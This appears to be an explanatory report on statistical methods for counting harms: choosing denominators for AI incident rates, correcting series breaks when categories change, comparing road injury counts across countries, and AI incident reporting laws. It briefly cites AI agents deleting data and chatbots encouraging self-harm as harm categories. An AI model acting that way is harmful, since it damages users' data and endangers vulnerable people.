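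An average for all users can also hide a growing danger to one group. Many of the best-known suicide cases involve teenagers, and some teenagers prefer chatbots that play a character and tend to agree with them. The largest such service, Character.AI, grew from 28 million monthly users in 2024 to 45 million in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues suggest studying teenagers and these services separately, but OpenAI's published percentages can't be used for that.

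### Why attacks have no usable denominator

Distance driven is a measure of drivers' exposure to crashes, and the car's odometer records it. Criminals who send fake investment videos don't report how many people received them, and most people who ignore the videos don't report them either.

Records of cyberattacks on banks and other financial firms show that a rate based on known attacks can be misleading. Mengesha and colleagues examined two years of data published by the telecoms company Verizon. Among large financial firms, 87% of recorded security incidents were confirmed data breaches in the first year and 96% in the second. These firms surely stop more than a tenth of the attacks they face. They probably handle failed attacks themselves and wait until a serious breach to call in the outside investigators who supply Verizon's data. Recorded breaches fell from 117 to 50 at large firms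 but rose from 927 to 1,300 across the whole sector, so even the direction of the trend was unclear, and Mengesha and colleagues declined to classify it.

Dividing by the number of people who could be attacked is easier but adds little. About 249 million American adults use the internet, and that number has barely changed since 2023. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. Complaints per internet user rose by almost exactly the same percentage, so the rate doesn't show whether there were more attacks or whether a larger share of them succeeded.

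Even with a perfect count of attempts, the success rate could be falsely reassuring. Suppose criminals send 1,000 fake videos in one year and deceive ten people. The next year, AI makes the videos so cheap that they send 10,000 and deceive 20. The success rate falls from 1% to 0.2%, though twice as many people lose money. This rate is useful for testing a bank's defences, but victims per 100,000 residents is a better measure for the public if it comes from a survey. Mengesha and colleagues cite research suggesting that only about 5% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a consumer organisation, so complaints could rise sharply with no increase in fraud.

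### When to publish no rate

Mengesha and colleagues rank their evidence in four tiers. A direct count is best, followed by a combination of partial sources, then a range from experts. In the last tier, they abstain because the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree.

The researchers also called the trend in wrongful arrests based on facial recognition unclassifiable, although they thought experts' estimates might help. Civil liberties lawyers documented two cases in 2024, but the true number is unknown. The ideal denominator would be the number of facial recognition searches by police, but state and local forces, which run most of them, don't publish a full total. The researchers tried using the share of cities whose police use the technology, but the last survey was in 2020, and extending its trend to 2024 gave estimates from 20% to 41%. That share also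 doesn't show how many searches each police force ran.

Small counts are another reason not to report a trend, even with a perfect denominator. Iceland's road deaths rose from eight in 2023 to 13 in 2024, an increase of 62.5%. The approximate 95% margin for a count of *n* separate events is ±1.96√*n*, or about seven deaths either way for 13, so chance alone could easily explain the increase. The International Transport Forum leaves Iceland out of its chart of long-term changes for this reason. The researchers' software does not report a trend if either period has fewer than three matching incidents. With only two AIID matches in 2024, the self-harm question would have failed that test, and its result depends on estimates from OpenAI's data instead.

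A database keeper should also withhold a rate if its numerator and denominator differ in scope, such as worldwide harms divided by American users. The keeper can still publish the count, with a note on which figure is missing and who holds it. This is more useful than a blank cell because a regulator or researcher then knows what to ask for.

### What AI companies would have to release

A company's total number of users is a poor denominator for most harms, since few of them ever ask about suicide or let an agent change a database. Each harm needs its own measure of opportunity:

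| Harm | Denominator for routine rates | Who holds the figures |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot encourages self-harm | Conversations about self-harm | Chatbot companies |
| An AI scribe adds a false statement | Appointments transcribed | Scribe companies and clinics |
| An AI agent deletes data | Tasks in which the agent could delete data | Agent developers and their customers |
| Police arrest the wrong person after a face match | Searches, and arrests that followed them | Police forces and software suppliers |

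For the first row, chatbot companies would have to publish monthly counts of relevant conversations by country, age group and product. They would also need to give the error rates of the software that finds these conversations, since a more sensitive detector would make exposure appear to rise. Conversation length matters too, because some models' replies get worse as a conversation goes on.

Companies would also have to publish, for each model version, how many real conversations they sampled, how many of those had harmful replies, and the scoring rules. Mengesha and colleagues had to work partly from charts and relative changes, which made OpenAI's percentages harder to interpret. As of May 2026, Google had not released even the share of Gemini users who have conversations about suicide.

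Current laws are unlikely to produce these figures. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform in use, but it doesn't specify how. The reporting laws in California and New York cover only a few developers and the most severe events, and neither requires public disclosure. Companies could publish monthly totals by country and age group without releasing conversations, and these totals would reveal little about any individual user.

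## Changing categories without breaking the trend

Comparing rates over time makes sense only if the numerator counts the same thing in every period. When the people who maintain a database revise its categories, a count can jump even though nothing in the world has changed. Statisticians call this a series break. Norway's new rule for broken thigh bones caused one in 2005. Revisions are unavoidable because vehicles, medicine and software change, but maintainers can measure the break and often correct for it.

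### From an officer's judgement to a list of injuries

British police classify everyone who survives a crash with injuries as slightly or seriously injured. Officers used to decide the severity themselves, guided by an agreed definition. Under the newer systems, an officer picks the casualty's injuries from a list, and software sets the severity from the worst one. The list in the Department for Transport's *Guide to severity adjustments for reported road casualties Great Britain* classes a broken collarbone or a deep cut as serious, and whiplash, bruising and shock as slight.

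Some officers would have recorded a cyclist with a broken hand as slightly injured, but the new software always records her as seriously injured. Early analysis suggested that the new systems had added 5 to 15% to the national count of serious injuries. Only about half of English forces had switched by then, so the rise within the forces that had switched must have been larger. For example, if those forces accounted for half of all serious injuries and the national total rose by 10%, their count would have risen by 20%.

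Forces switched at different times, which made the break harder to see. Surrey switched first, in November 2012, a large group followed in late 2015 and early 2016, Scotland switched in 2019, and 33 forces had switched by the end of 2024. Suppose ten forces each record 1,000 serious injuries a year and the new system records 20% more. If all ten switch on the same day, the total jumps from 10,000 to 12,000, and readers will look for an explanation. If two switch each year, the total rises by about 4% a year for five years, as it might if the roads were getting more dangerous. That rise would almost exactly hide a real fall of 3.5% a year.

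Staggered adoption also has an advantage, because the forces that haven't switched yet show what happened to serious injuries where the recording method stayed the same.

### A probability for every past casualty

The older statistical records contain the officer's decision but no list of injuries, so nobody could simply apply the new rule to them. Statisticians at the ONS instead built a logistic regression, a two-outcome version of the Norwegian model for X59 deaths. It estimates the probability that the new system would have recorded a casualty as serious:

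probability of serious = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−score))

The score depends on the type of road user, the weather, whether an officer attended and other facts. According to the Department for Transport's *Update to severity adjustments methodology*, each police force also has its own starting level, trend and effect of switching systems. To adjust an old record, the statisticians include the switching effect in the score, as if the force had already switched.

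Suppose a group of pedestrians has a score of −1.73 under the old system, which gives a 15% probability of serious injury. If switching to the new system adds 0.4, the score becomes −1.33 and the probability 21%. Among 1,000 such pedestrians, the adjusted count would be about 209 serious injuries instead of 150. The Department adds up the probabilities without first classifying each casualty as "serious" or "slight", so it avoids the error that made the Norwegian model miss the rarer causes of death.

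The switching effect can't be measured for a force that hasn't switched, so the model uses the effect for the median force among those that have. This is a weak assumption, because the size of the break depends on how a force recorded injuries before. Durham has few casualties and had time to check their severity, and its old system was already similar to the new one. Its recorded serious injuries stayed fairly stable after the switch, while the Metropolitan Police's in London rose markedly. In Gloucestershire, the adjusted figures from before the switch are lower than the recorded ones, perhaps because its officers already classed more injuries as serious than other forces did.

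Using the median also makes one force's estimates depend on unrelated forces. When the Department merged the Scottish forces into one for the model, a different force became the median, and the estimates changed for forces that had not yet switched.

Northamptonshire caused a bigger problem when it adopted injury-based reporting in January 2024, using different software from the earlier forces. Adding its data had a large effect on the model, for reasons the Department does not fully understand, and the model itself may be at fault. Because of this effect, the Department treated Northamptonshire as if it had never switched when producing the 2024 statistics. Leaving out data because they change the answer is usually bad practice, but the Department disclosed the decision and planned further work for 2026.

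The Welsh Government's *Chief statistician’s update* (2026) compares a model fitted to data from all of Great Britain with one fitted to Wales alone. The statisticians chose the British model. The Welsh model consistently estimated more serious injuries, but most of its injury-based data came from two years in Dyfed-Powys, a largely rural area.

The Department's guide explains when to use the adjusted figures. In simplified form, its rules are:

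| Comparison | Figures to use |
|---|---|
| One force, with all years before its switch or all years after | Unadjusted |
| One force, with the switch in the middle | Adjusted |
| Several forces, all using injury lists throughout | Unadjusted |
| Several forces, none using injury lists at any point | Unadjusted |
| Any mixture of the two methods | Adjusted |

The fourth rule permits too much. The *Update* acknowledges that forces relying on officers' judgement have hidden differences in what they count as "serious", so comparing their unadjusted figures may reveal little about their roads. Deaths and total casualties need no adjustment, because the switch changes only how casualties are divided between slight and serious.

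### When past figures keep changing

The Department reruns the model whenever it adds new data, which revises the adjusted figures as far back as 2004. These revisions are usually small. Adding one year of data changed the annual national trends by less than 0.5%, although figures for forces that had switched in 2019 changed by 2 to 8%.

A change of method can matter more. When the Department replaced its earlier method with the regression described above, its adjusted figures for serious injuries rose by 9% for 2013 but only 1% for 2018. A flat trend between those years under the old method would have become a 7% fall under the new one. The Department expects broad trends to survive even major changes to the regression, but this change is a reason for caution.

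Revisions also change the baselines that targets are measured against. National Highways, which runs England's main roads, had to halve the number of people killed or seriously injured from its 2005–2009 average. Highways Magazine reported that the annual adjustment had lowered that average from 3,100 to 2,999. The 2025 figure of 1,875 was therefore a 37.5% reduction, but it would have been 39.5% against the old baseline. The company missed the target either way, but in a closer case, a routine rerun of the model could make a company miss a target it would otherwise have met.

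An earlier correction was much simpler because the old records contained the necessary facts. Until 2020, the CRASH system, which many forces use, also took account of whether a casualty had gone into hospital. When this changed, the Department for Transport reclassified the old CRASH cases under the new rule. According to its *Revisions to road casualty statistics*, fewer than 1,500 casualties moved from serious to slight across 2012 to 2019, and the correction was needed only once. Even this small change lowered the adjusted number of serious injuries by 2 to 3%, because the adjustment model is fitted to CRASH records and then applied to other forces.

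The Department for Transport doesn't routinely revise a year's data after closing it, except for the severity adjustments. It publishes a probability for every casualty who survived, so researchers can calculate their own adjusted totals. But *Reported road casualties in Great Britain* warns that anyone who wants to reproduce an older published figure needs the file from that year's release.

The Office for Statistics Regulation has accredited the adjusted figures. The Department for Transport told the regulator that it would publish both the adjusted and unadjusted series at least until every police force has switched. The Department's headline figures have used the adjusted series since May 2026, according to its *Reported road casualties Great Britain* (2026).

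### Coding the same deaths twice

The United States replaced ICD-9 with ICD-10 for all deaths from the start of 1999. A single date made the break easy to find, and bridge coding made it possible to measure. In bridge coding, statisticians code the same cases under both classifications, then divide the new count by the old one:

comparability ratio = cases in a category under the new classification ÷ cases under the old

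*Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10* (Anderson, Miniño and colleagues, 2001) used 1,852,671 deaths from 1996, 80% of that year's total. Software did most of the coding. The next table compares the early ratios with the final ones in the CDC's *Comparability ratio*. The early poisoning figure comes from the Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratios for 113 Selected Causes of Death*.

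| Cause of death | Early ratio | Final ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents | 1.0303 | 1.0251 |
| Falls | 0.8409 | Not in the CDC's table |
| Motor vehicle accidents | 0.8527, revised to 0.9754 | 0.9527 |
| Accidental poisoning | 0.89 | 1.0365 |
| Suicide | About 1 | 1.0022 |
| Homicide | About 1 | 1.0020 |

Coders attributed 16% fewer deaths to falls under ICD-10 than under ICD-9 because they no longer assumed that an unexplained fracture came from a fall and instead used X59, the code for an unspecified factor. The early comparability ratio for motor vehicles was low because ICD-10 coders could no longer assume that a "vehicle" had a motor. American officials then decided to keep that assumption for accidents on a road or highway, which removed most of the break in the trend.

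In the early study, accidental poisoning appeared to lose 11% of its deaths under ICD-10, but the final ratio shows a gain of almost 4%. The reversal may have happened because the early study left out most of the roughly 450,000 records that the software had rejected, including some external causes and drug reactions. A new classification is likely to affect hard-to-code cases most, so an overlap sample should include them.

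At the national level, a good ratio can prevent a serious misreading. Deaths from influenza and pneumonia fell 31%, from 91,871 in 1998 to 63,686 in 1999. Multiplying the 1998 figure by its ratio of 0.6982 gives 64,144, so the comparable fall was 0.7%.

Comparability ratios also go out of date. The ratio for Alzheimer's disease was 1.55 for 1996 deaths, mainly because ICD-10 assigned phrases such as "Alzheimer's-type dementia" to Alzheimer's disease, while ICD-9 had put them elsewhere. Doctors used such phrases more often each year, and Anderson and colleagues estimated that the ratio would have been at least 1.69 for 1998 deaths. An overlap sample should therefore use records from as close to the switch as possible.

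A ratio of 1 doesn't prove that a category is unchanged, since equal numbers of deaths may have moved in and out.

### A national ratio in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's health department multiplied the state's 1998 death counts by the national ratios. The results for falls and for the category that includes X59 are hard to believe. The table adds percentage changes and a combined row to the department's figures.

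| Deaths in Wisconsin | 1998 | 1998 × ratio | 1999 | Change without ratio | Change with ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | 520 | 437 | 595 | +14% | +36% |
| Other and unspecified non-transport accidents | 246 | 349 | 254 | +3% | −27% |
| Both | 766 | 786 | 849 | +11% | +8% |

If the national ratios had suited Wisconsin, about 83 deaths would have moved out of falls and the second category would have gained about 100, but it gained only eight. This is probably because Wisconsin's doctors had been describing the falls on their certificates all along, since Cheng and colleagues' figures show few unspecified accident deaths among older people there. The true rise in falls was therefore probably closer to 14% than to 36%. The combined row is the safest guide, because it hardly depends on how coders divided the deaths between the two categories.

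The CDC warns that ratios may not suit particular ages, races or sexes, and Anderson and colleagues extend the warning to states. The same problem could arise if the maintainers of an AI database applied a ratio measured on American news stories to incidents in India.

Wisconsin's table also used the first motor vehicle ratio, 0.85, which was later revised. With that ratio, the increase in deaths between 1998 and 1999 is 19%. It is 6% with the final ratio and 1% in the raw counts. Corrected figures need to include the date and version of the ratio used.

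### The hospital switch of October 2015

American hospitals switched to ICD-10-CM on 1 October 2015. *Impact of ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM coding transition on trauma hospitalization trends* (Sebastião, Metzger and colleagues, 2021) measured the resulting break in injury trends without coding any stay twice. It used 274,439 hospital stays for injury among people aged 19 to 44 in 12 states, from 2011 to 2017. For each category, it fitted one line to the months before the switch and another to the months after, then measured the gap between the lines at the switch.

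The share of stays coded as unintentional immediately rose by 1.1 percentage points, while the share coded as assault fell by 1.0 and the share coded as undetermined intent fell by 0.15. This fits the new default, which is to code injuries of unknown intent as accidents. This method cannot distinguish the effect of the coding change from a real drop in violence in the same month, which is its main weakness compared with bridge coding. But violence is unlikely to have fallen suddenly across 12 states just as the hospitals changed their codes.

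A jump of only one point doesn't mean the codes were nearly right, and in Miller and colleagues' gunshot cases they weren't, either before or after the switch.

More detail also made coding slower. The number of injury diagnosis codes grew from about 2,600 to 43,000, and external cause codes from 1,300 to 7,500. The share of stays with any external cause code fell from 97.1% in September 2015 to 93.4% in October, with an estimated drop of 22.8 points in Nevada. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis in eight states where coding had stayed above 90% complete and found similar changes in intent.

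Converting new codes into old ones can itself break the trend. To compare severity across the switch, the researchers used official tables that translate ICD-10-CM codes into ICD-9-CM codes. Some new codes match several old ones of different severity. When the software was set to use the most severe match, the share of severe injuries jumped by 6.7 percentage points. When it was set to use the least severe, there was no significant jump. The public version of the software also failed to recognise some new codes and scored them as zero. Under the least-severe rule, the share of mild injuries appeared to jump by 9.9 points with this fault and by 4.0 points after the researchers fixed it.

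### Re-coding the AI archive

AI databases can often avoid such conversions. The AIID stores the full text of its reports, so a language model can reclassify a 2018 incident under 2026 categories. This is like the Department's correction of old CRASH cases, except that the stored text can support categories nobody had thought of when the incident happened.

The MIT tracker's harm scale grew from 10 categories to 13 when its developers added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to know what is true), and child sexual exploitation and abuse. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the tracker's software has classified all the incidents on the 13-category scale, including those from before the change. The count for psychological harm therefore doesn't start from zero in the year the category was added.

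The *June 2025 Update of AI Incident Tracker* (2025) describes an earlier, more extensive revision that introduced a new version of the tool, changed the severity scale from 0–10 to 1–5, and tried to remove ambiguities from the definitions. The tracker's developer reclassified the full dataset, which then ran to incident 1116, so the years stayed consistent with one another. But because the tool and the scale changed together, comparing severity before and after the update can't separate their effects.

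Besides saving labour, re-coding by machine lets researchers combine datasets that different groups had classified under different systems, as Mylius points out.

### What re-coding can't recover

A model re-coding old incidents can use only the facts that reporters wrote down. Suppose a database adds a field for whether a chatbot's maker knew that a user was a child. If 60 of 100 stories from 2026 mention this but only five of 100 from 2023 do, re-coding will produce a steep rise in known cases, regardless of what the companies knew. A falling share of cases coded "not stated" would reveal the problem, and the database's keeper might have to start the series in a later year. Similarly, Transport Scotland's *Reported number of casualties* adjusts severity figures from 2004 to 2019 but warns that figures from before 2004 are not directly comparable with those for later years.

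Re-coding also cannot add incidents that editors never collected. In its roundup for August to October 2025, the AI Incident Database reported that its editors had begun tracking harms to "epistemic integrity" more actively. If the MIT tracker shows a rise in epistemic harm after that, some of the rise may come from the more active tracking, even though one model has classified every year in the same way.

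Older incidents have also had more time to accumulate evidence. A case from 2018 may now include a court judgment and several investigations, while one from last month may have only a single news story. Re-coding both from everything on file could make older incidents look more harmful. For trends, the model should classify each incident only from reports published within a fixed period, such as a year after the first report. The AIID records the date of every report, so this would be easy. The keeper could still use later evidence in a separate, fuller record of each case.

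The model may label reports using later information from its training data. A model trained in 2026, for example, could use the outcome of a famous 2019 lawsuit even if the stored reports don't mention it. Requiring a supporting quotation for each label, as Allmendinger and colleagues did, would catch much of this.

Finally, the classifier keeps changing. The MIT AI Risk Repository reports that its tool was developed iteratively and agrees with expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other. Two versions could both meet this standard and still classify the same incidents differently, so each full re-coding may revise the figures for every past year, as the British model does.

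### A revision procedure for AI databases

Each set of labels needs a version number that covers the taxonomy, the model and the prompt. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* identifies CSET's current taxonomy as CSETv1, which distinguishes it from the earlier CSETv0. MIT's 10-category and 13-category scales, however, are both online under the title "Harm Taxonomy" with no version number, so a citation to that title could mean either one.

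Revisions should take effect for every coder on one fixed date, preferably at the start of a counting year. Between revisions, editors can collect proposals and read the cases coded "other specified". If a new kind of harm must be tracked before the next revision, they can give it a provisional tag without changing the main categories.

Before the switch, the keeper should classify the same incidents under the old and new versions. If both the model and the scale are changing, this takes three runs. Here is a hypothetical example:

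| Model | Scale | Incidents with serious financial loss | Ratio to the previous run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 100 | – |
| New | Old | 130 | 1.30 |
| New | New | 143 | 1.10 |

The total rises by 43%, and the middle run shows that most of the increase comes from the new model. AI companies withdraw old models, so the keeper has to do these runs while both versions are available. A ratio can't show which version is more accurate, so the runs should include the reference set of carefully settled labels.

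Where people do the coding, the overlap will usually be a sample, and its ratio needs a margin of error. Suppose coders apply two versions of a taxonomy to 300 incidents. The old version puts 40 in a category and the new one puts 46, with 36 in both. The ratio is 46 ÷ 40, or 1.15. With *b* as the number only in the old category (4) and *c* as the number only in the new one (10), the approximate 95% range is

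1.15 × exp(±1.96 × √((*b* + *c*) ÷ (40 × 46)))

or 0.97 to 1.36. That sample can't establish whether the category grew at all. If a model can re-code the whole archive, the keeper should publish the re-coded counts and use ratios only for records that nobody can re-code.

The keeper should publish *b* and *c* along with the ratio, because equal movements in and out give a ratio of 1 however many cases moved. A new category with no predecessor has no ratio because its old count is zero, so a table showing where its cases were previously classified is more useful.

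The old series should stay online, unchanged and under its own version number, so readers can check claims that relied on it. The new series should include all the re-coded years, with a log of what changed and why. Anyone who sets a target, such as halving a type of incident by 2030, should decide in advance whether revisions will move the baseline. In either case, the baseline and the latest count must come from the same release.

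Revisions to past figures can eventually stop. The Welsh Government plans to rerun its model every year until there is enough Welsh data and the changes are minimal, then make the adjusted figures final. AI databases could do the same for years that receive few new reports and whose labels hardly change under a new model.

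## Comparing counts between countries

Bridge coding works because one office can code the same cases under both classifications. Countries rarely code each other's cases, so when their road injury counts differ, it is hard to tell whether they had different numbers of injuries or recorded them differently. European governments have spent more than a decade trying to make their counts of serious road injuries comparable, with limited success.

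### Serious road injuries in Europe

In 2013, Belgium classed a road casualty as seriously injured if they spent more than 24 hours in hospital, while Austria required more than 24 days of impaired health. *An overview of serious road injuries in EU countries*, by Breen, Laiou and Yannis, lists many other rules from that year. Hungary counted injuries that needed hospital care or took more than eight days to heal, Slovakia relied partly on a doctor's opinion, and Estonia, Finland and Italy had no definition of serious injury.

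In 2013, EU member states agreed on a common definition, MAIS3+, which covers casualties whose worst injury scores 3 or more on the Abbreviated Injury Scale. The next table applies this definition and the Belgian and Austrian rules to three invented casualties.

| Casualty | Belgium | Austria | MAIS3+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken wrist, home the same day, five weeks to heal | Slight | Serious | No |
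| Concussion, two nights in hospital, well after two weeks | Serious | Slight | No |
| Broken thigh bone, a week in hospital, months to heal | Serious | Serious | Yes |

Belgium and Austria would each report two serious injuries, but only one person would appear in both counts. The MAIS score depends on the damage to the body rather than the length of the hospital stay, so it should vary less with local practice. It also identifies injuries with lasting effects. According to *Serious Road Traffic Injuries in Europe*, which summarises the EU research project SafetyCube, about three quarters of MAIS3+ casualties have not fully recovered three years after the crash.

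Police officers can't score injuries at the roadside, so every estimate of MAIS3+ needs hospital data at some point. The European Commission lists three methods:

- Multiply the police count by a correction factor taken from a sample of hospital records.
- Count the patients in hospital data.
- Link police and hospital records for the same people.

Correction factors work badly when the mix of crashes changes. *Reducing Serious Injuries on European Roads* (European Transport Safety Council, 2025) cites a Dutch study in which police had records of about 65% of seriously injured people when a motor vehicle was involved and 12% when none was, as when a cyclist falls. Suppose a country has 1,000 serious injuries of each kind. The police record 650 and 120, or 770 in total, so the correction factor is 2,000 ÷ 770, or about 2.6. If injuries without a motor vehicle then rise to 1,500 and nothing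 else changes, the police record 830 injuries, and the same factor gives an estimate of about 2,160 when the true total is 2,500.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True serious injuries | 2,000 | 2,500 | +25% |
| Police records | 770 | 830 | +8% |
| Police records × 2.6 | 2,000 | about 2,160 | +8% |

The corrected figures show less than a third of the increase. Separate correction factors for the two kinds of crash would have shown all of it. Using another country's factor is even riskier. An earlier EU project estimated factors for eight countries in the hope of applying them elsewhere, but the factors varied too widely from country to country.

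Hospital data also include injuries from every cause, so analysts must pick out the road casualties, and they can miss those whose records lack an external cause code. Most hospitals code injuries in the ICD, and these codes have to be converted to the injury scale. Swedish hospitals avoid the conversion by scoring injuries directly on the scale. Linking hospital and police records would help with missing causes, but Poland can't do this because its hospital data lack personal identity numbers.

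SafetyCube's researchers applied different methods to the same data and got different estimates. Two countries with identical casualties could therefore publish different MAIS3+ figures, and the researchers advised caution in comparing them.

### More deaths than serious injuries

The number of serious injuries per road death is a rough check on the results. The 2014 figures below come from *How does the Dutch number of road injuries compare to that elsewhere?*, by SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute. The later ones are ETSC's averages for 2021–2023 or the nearest available years.

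| MAIS3+ injuries per road death | 2014 | About 2021–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 13 | 11 |
| Switzerland | 12 | – |
| Israel | – | 7 |
| Belgium | – | 6 |
| Finland | – | 2 |
| Cyprus | 1.8 | 1 |
| Lithuania | – | Less than 1 |
| Poland | 0.6 | – |

Taken literally, the Polish figure means that crashes killed more people than they seriously injured. Part of the spread between countries is real, because cyclists are often badly hurt but less often killed. The Netherlands has almost 20 serious injuries per death among cyclists and about five among other road users. If cyclists accounted for 40% of deaths, the overall ratio would be 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 5, or about 11. Without cyclists it would still be about five, so cycling could explain a gap between 11 and five, but hardly one between 11 and less than one. Missing records probably account for much of the rest.

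National definitions produce an even wider range, from one serious injury per death in Greece to about 21 in Germany. German police have to attend every crash that injures someone, so Germany records more of its injured survivors. The gap may therefore come mainly from more complete recording rather than from German crashes causing more serious injuries.

Police coverage varies widely elsewhere too. Norwegian police records contain about 37% of serious injuries. The Swiss police recorded 3,933 serious injuries in 2021, about 66% of the number estimated from a household survey. If both countries had the same true rate of serious injury, Switzerland's police-recorded rate would still be nearly 80% higher than Norway's.

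The European Court of Auditors complained in 2024 that the Commission could not get an accurate overview of serious injuries in the EU. The Commission accepted the auditors' recommendations. Meanwhile, ETSC mostly compares each country with its own past. Serious injuries in 24 EU countries fell by 13% from 2013 to 2023, while deaths across the EU fell by 16%. Undercounting distorts such a trend only if the share of injuries that police record changes over time.

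ETSC recommends that governments collect MAIS3+ and keep their national definitions as well. This preserves the old trend while the new measure improves.

### When an estimate replaces the official count

Deaths are easier to compare, since most countries use the 30-day rule, but many countries miss a large share of them. The WHO therefore publishes its own estimate beside each government's figure. *Assessing the impact of the WHO Global Status Reports on Road Safety* (Segui-Gomez, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a review written mostly by WHO staff, puts the total of these estimates at about twice the number of deaths that governments report. In 25 countries the estimate is at least four times the official figure.

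The Global Burden of Disease study (GBD) makes separate estimates, which can be far from both. Spencer, Alluhidan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the economic cost of road traffic crashes in Saudi Arabia*, compare these figures for road deaths:

| Road deaths in Saudi Arabia | 2019 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Health | 5,754 | – | 4,555 |
| WHO | – | 6,735 | – |
| GBD | 21,316 | – | – |

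Only 2019 allows a direct comparison, and the GBD estimate for that year is 3.7 times the official count. The WHO's figure for 2021 is 17% above the official count for 2019 and 48% above the one for 2022, so the WHO's and the ministry's figures are probably much closer to each other than either is to the GBD's.

The WHO and the GBD use different methods. The WHO relies on death registration where it is nearly complete and on statistical models elsewhere. *Global, regional, and national burden of road injuries 1990–2023* (Van der Lubbe, Moberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the GBD's procedure. GBD researchers gather death registrations, police records, surveys and interviews with relatives of the dead, then redistribute vaguely coded deaths. They fit many models with different predictors, such as a development index or the share of vehicles with two wheels, and combine the models that perform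 best. For a country with little data, the models use data from other countries and regions.

Hua, Ning and colleagues (2022), in *Coding quality of deaths and its impact on elderly unintentional fall mortality*, found that 71% of Saudi Arabia's registered injury deaths in 2009 had undetermined intent. Redistributing those deaths in proportion to the known causes would multiply the count for every known cause by 1 ÷ 0.29, or about 3.4. An estimator could therefore triple a count of crash deaths without finding any more crashes. This doesn't explain the gap in 2019, because the GBD's methods are more refined and the 2009 figure is from ten years earlier.

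Spencer and colleagues rejected the GBD figure for their main analysis, citing earlier evidence that the GBD overestimates road injuries. Bhalla and Harrison had raised the same objection about its estimates for much richer countries. Spencer's team used the ministry's counts, then repeated the calculation with the WHO's. The team valued each death at 9 million riyals, so the difference of 15,562 deaths between the GBD and ministry counts for 2019 would be worth about 140 billion riyals, slightly more than the team's estimate of what all crashes cost the country in 2022.

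The ministry's official count of 32,856 injuries for 2019 may also be incomplete. Spencer and colleagues suspect that it includes only people who spent at least 24 hours in hospital and misses some patients in private hospitals. A rule of thumb of ten injuries per death would give 57,540. The GBD estimate is over half a million, partly because it includes injuries that need only outpatient care.

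Governments can check a disputed estimate by matching police, hospital and death records. In the latest WHO survey, 88 countries said they had investigated the difference between their own count and the WHO's estimate, and several had begun to fix the problems they found. Without such a check, a fourfold gap could be due to a poor count, a poor estimate or both.

An estimate should at least come with a range. The GBD estimates that road deaths in 2023 were 7.5 per 100,000 people in high-income countries (95% interval 7.1 to 7.9) and 43.8 in low-income countries (31.7 to 56.0). The rate in low-income countries has risen by 16% since 1990 on the central estimate, but the interval runs from a 22% fall to an 86% rise, so it is unclear whether their roads became safer.

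World totals hide these disagreements. The GBD's total for 2023 is 1.34 million deaths, with an interval of 1.04 to 1.58 million, which includes the WHO's total of 1.19 million for 2021. The world totals can be close even when the estimates for Saudi Arabia are far apart, because errors in different countries partly cancel out.

A modelled figure is also a weak test of national policy. If the estimate for a country with few records is based mostly on neighbouring countries' data and the country's level of development, a successful campaign against speeding may hardly change the estimate.

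### A low count may mean poor coding

Two countries with similar rates of fatal falls can report very different rates if one records the cause of death less often. Suppose country A records 20 fatal falls per 100,000 older people and country B records 30, but 30% of all deaths in A have no stated cause, compared with 1% in B. If the deaths with no stated cause have the same mix of causes as the others, the corrected rates are 20 ÷ 0.70 and 30 ÷ 0.99, or about 29 and 30 per 100,000.

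Those percentages are close to what Hua and colleagues found in the WHO's mortality database for 1990 to 2019. The median share of deaths with an unspecified cause was 29% in low-income countries and 0.7% in high-income ones. The low-income figure is weak evidence because it is based on six years of data from one country. Most poor countries are missing from the database, and only 124 of the WHO's 194 member states had supplied at least one year of death data.

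Income is a poor guide to the quality of an individual country's data. Hua and colleagues reassigned vaguely coded deaths in proportion to known causes and measured how much this raised the death rate from falls among people aged 65 and over. In a typical year the rate rose by 3% in Cuba and Hungary, 60% in the United Kingdom, 70% in France and 78% in Sweden. If France and Hungary both recorded 50 fatal falls per 100,000, the corrected rates would be 85 and about 52. Norway's experience suggests that proportional redistribution assigns too few deaths to falls, so the corrections may need to be larger.

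The correction raised the rate by at least 50% in one or more years in 59 of the 94 countries analysed. It reversed the long-term trend in 18 of the 82 countries with at least five years of data.

### The laws on reporting AI incidents

Countries will soon count AI incidents under their own national definitions. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. California has since passed a law called SB 53, and the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (2026) says it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

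The EU's AI Act contains two separate duties. Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Article 55 applies to the companies behind the most powerful general-purpose models. The main rules compare as follows, with definitions condensed from Sidhu and colleagues and from act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*:

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Who reports | What is public |
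|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Providers of high-risk systems | No duty to publish reports |
| EU, Article 55 | A "serious incident" | Without undue delay | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | No duty to publish reports |
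| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with a model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; deception of the developer that materially raises such a risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Frontier developers | A yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same definition as California | 72 hours | Large frontier developers | No duty to publish reports |
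| OECD common framework | The OECD's definition of an incident | None | Anyone who adopts it | Up to the adopter |

Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed the high-risk rules it depends on. Most of them now start in December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products start in August 2028. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the duty as an early warning system for harmful patterns, but that system will have little data until the rules start. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

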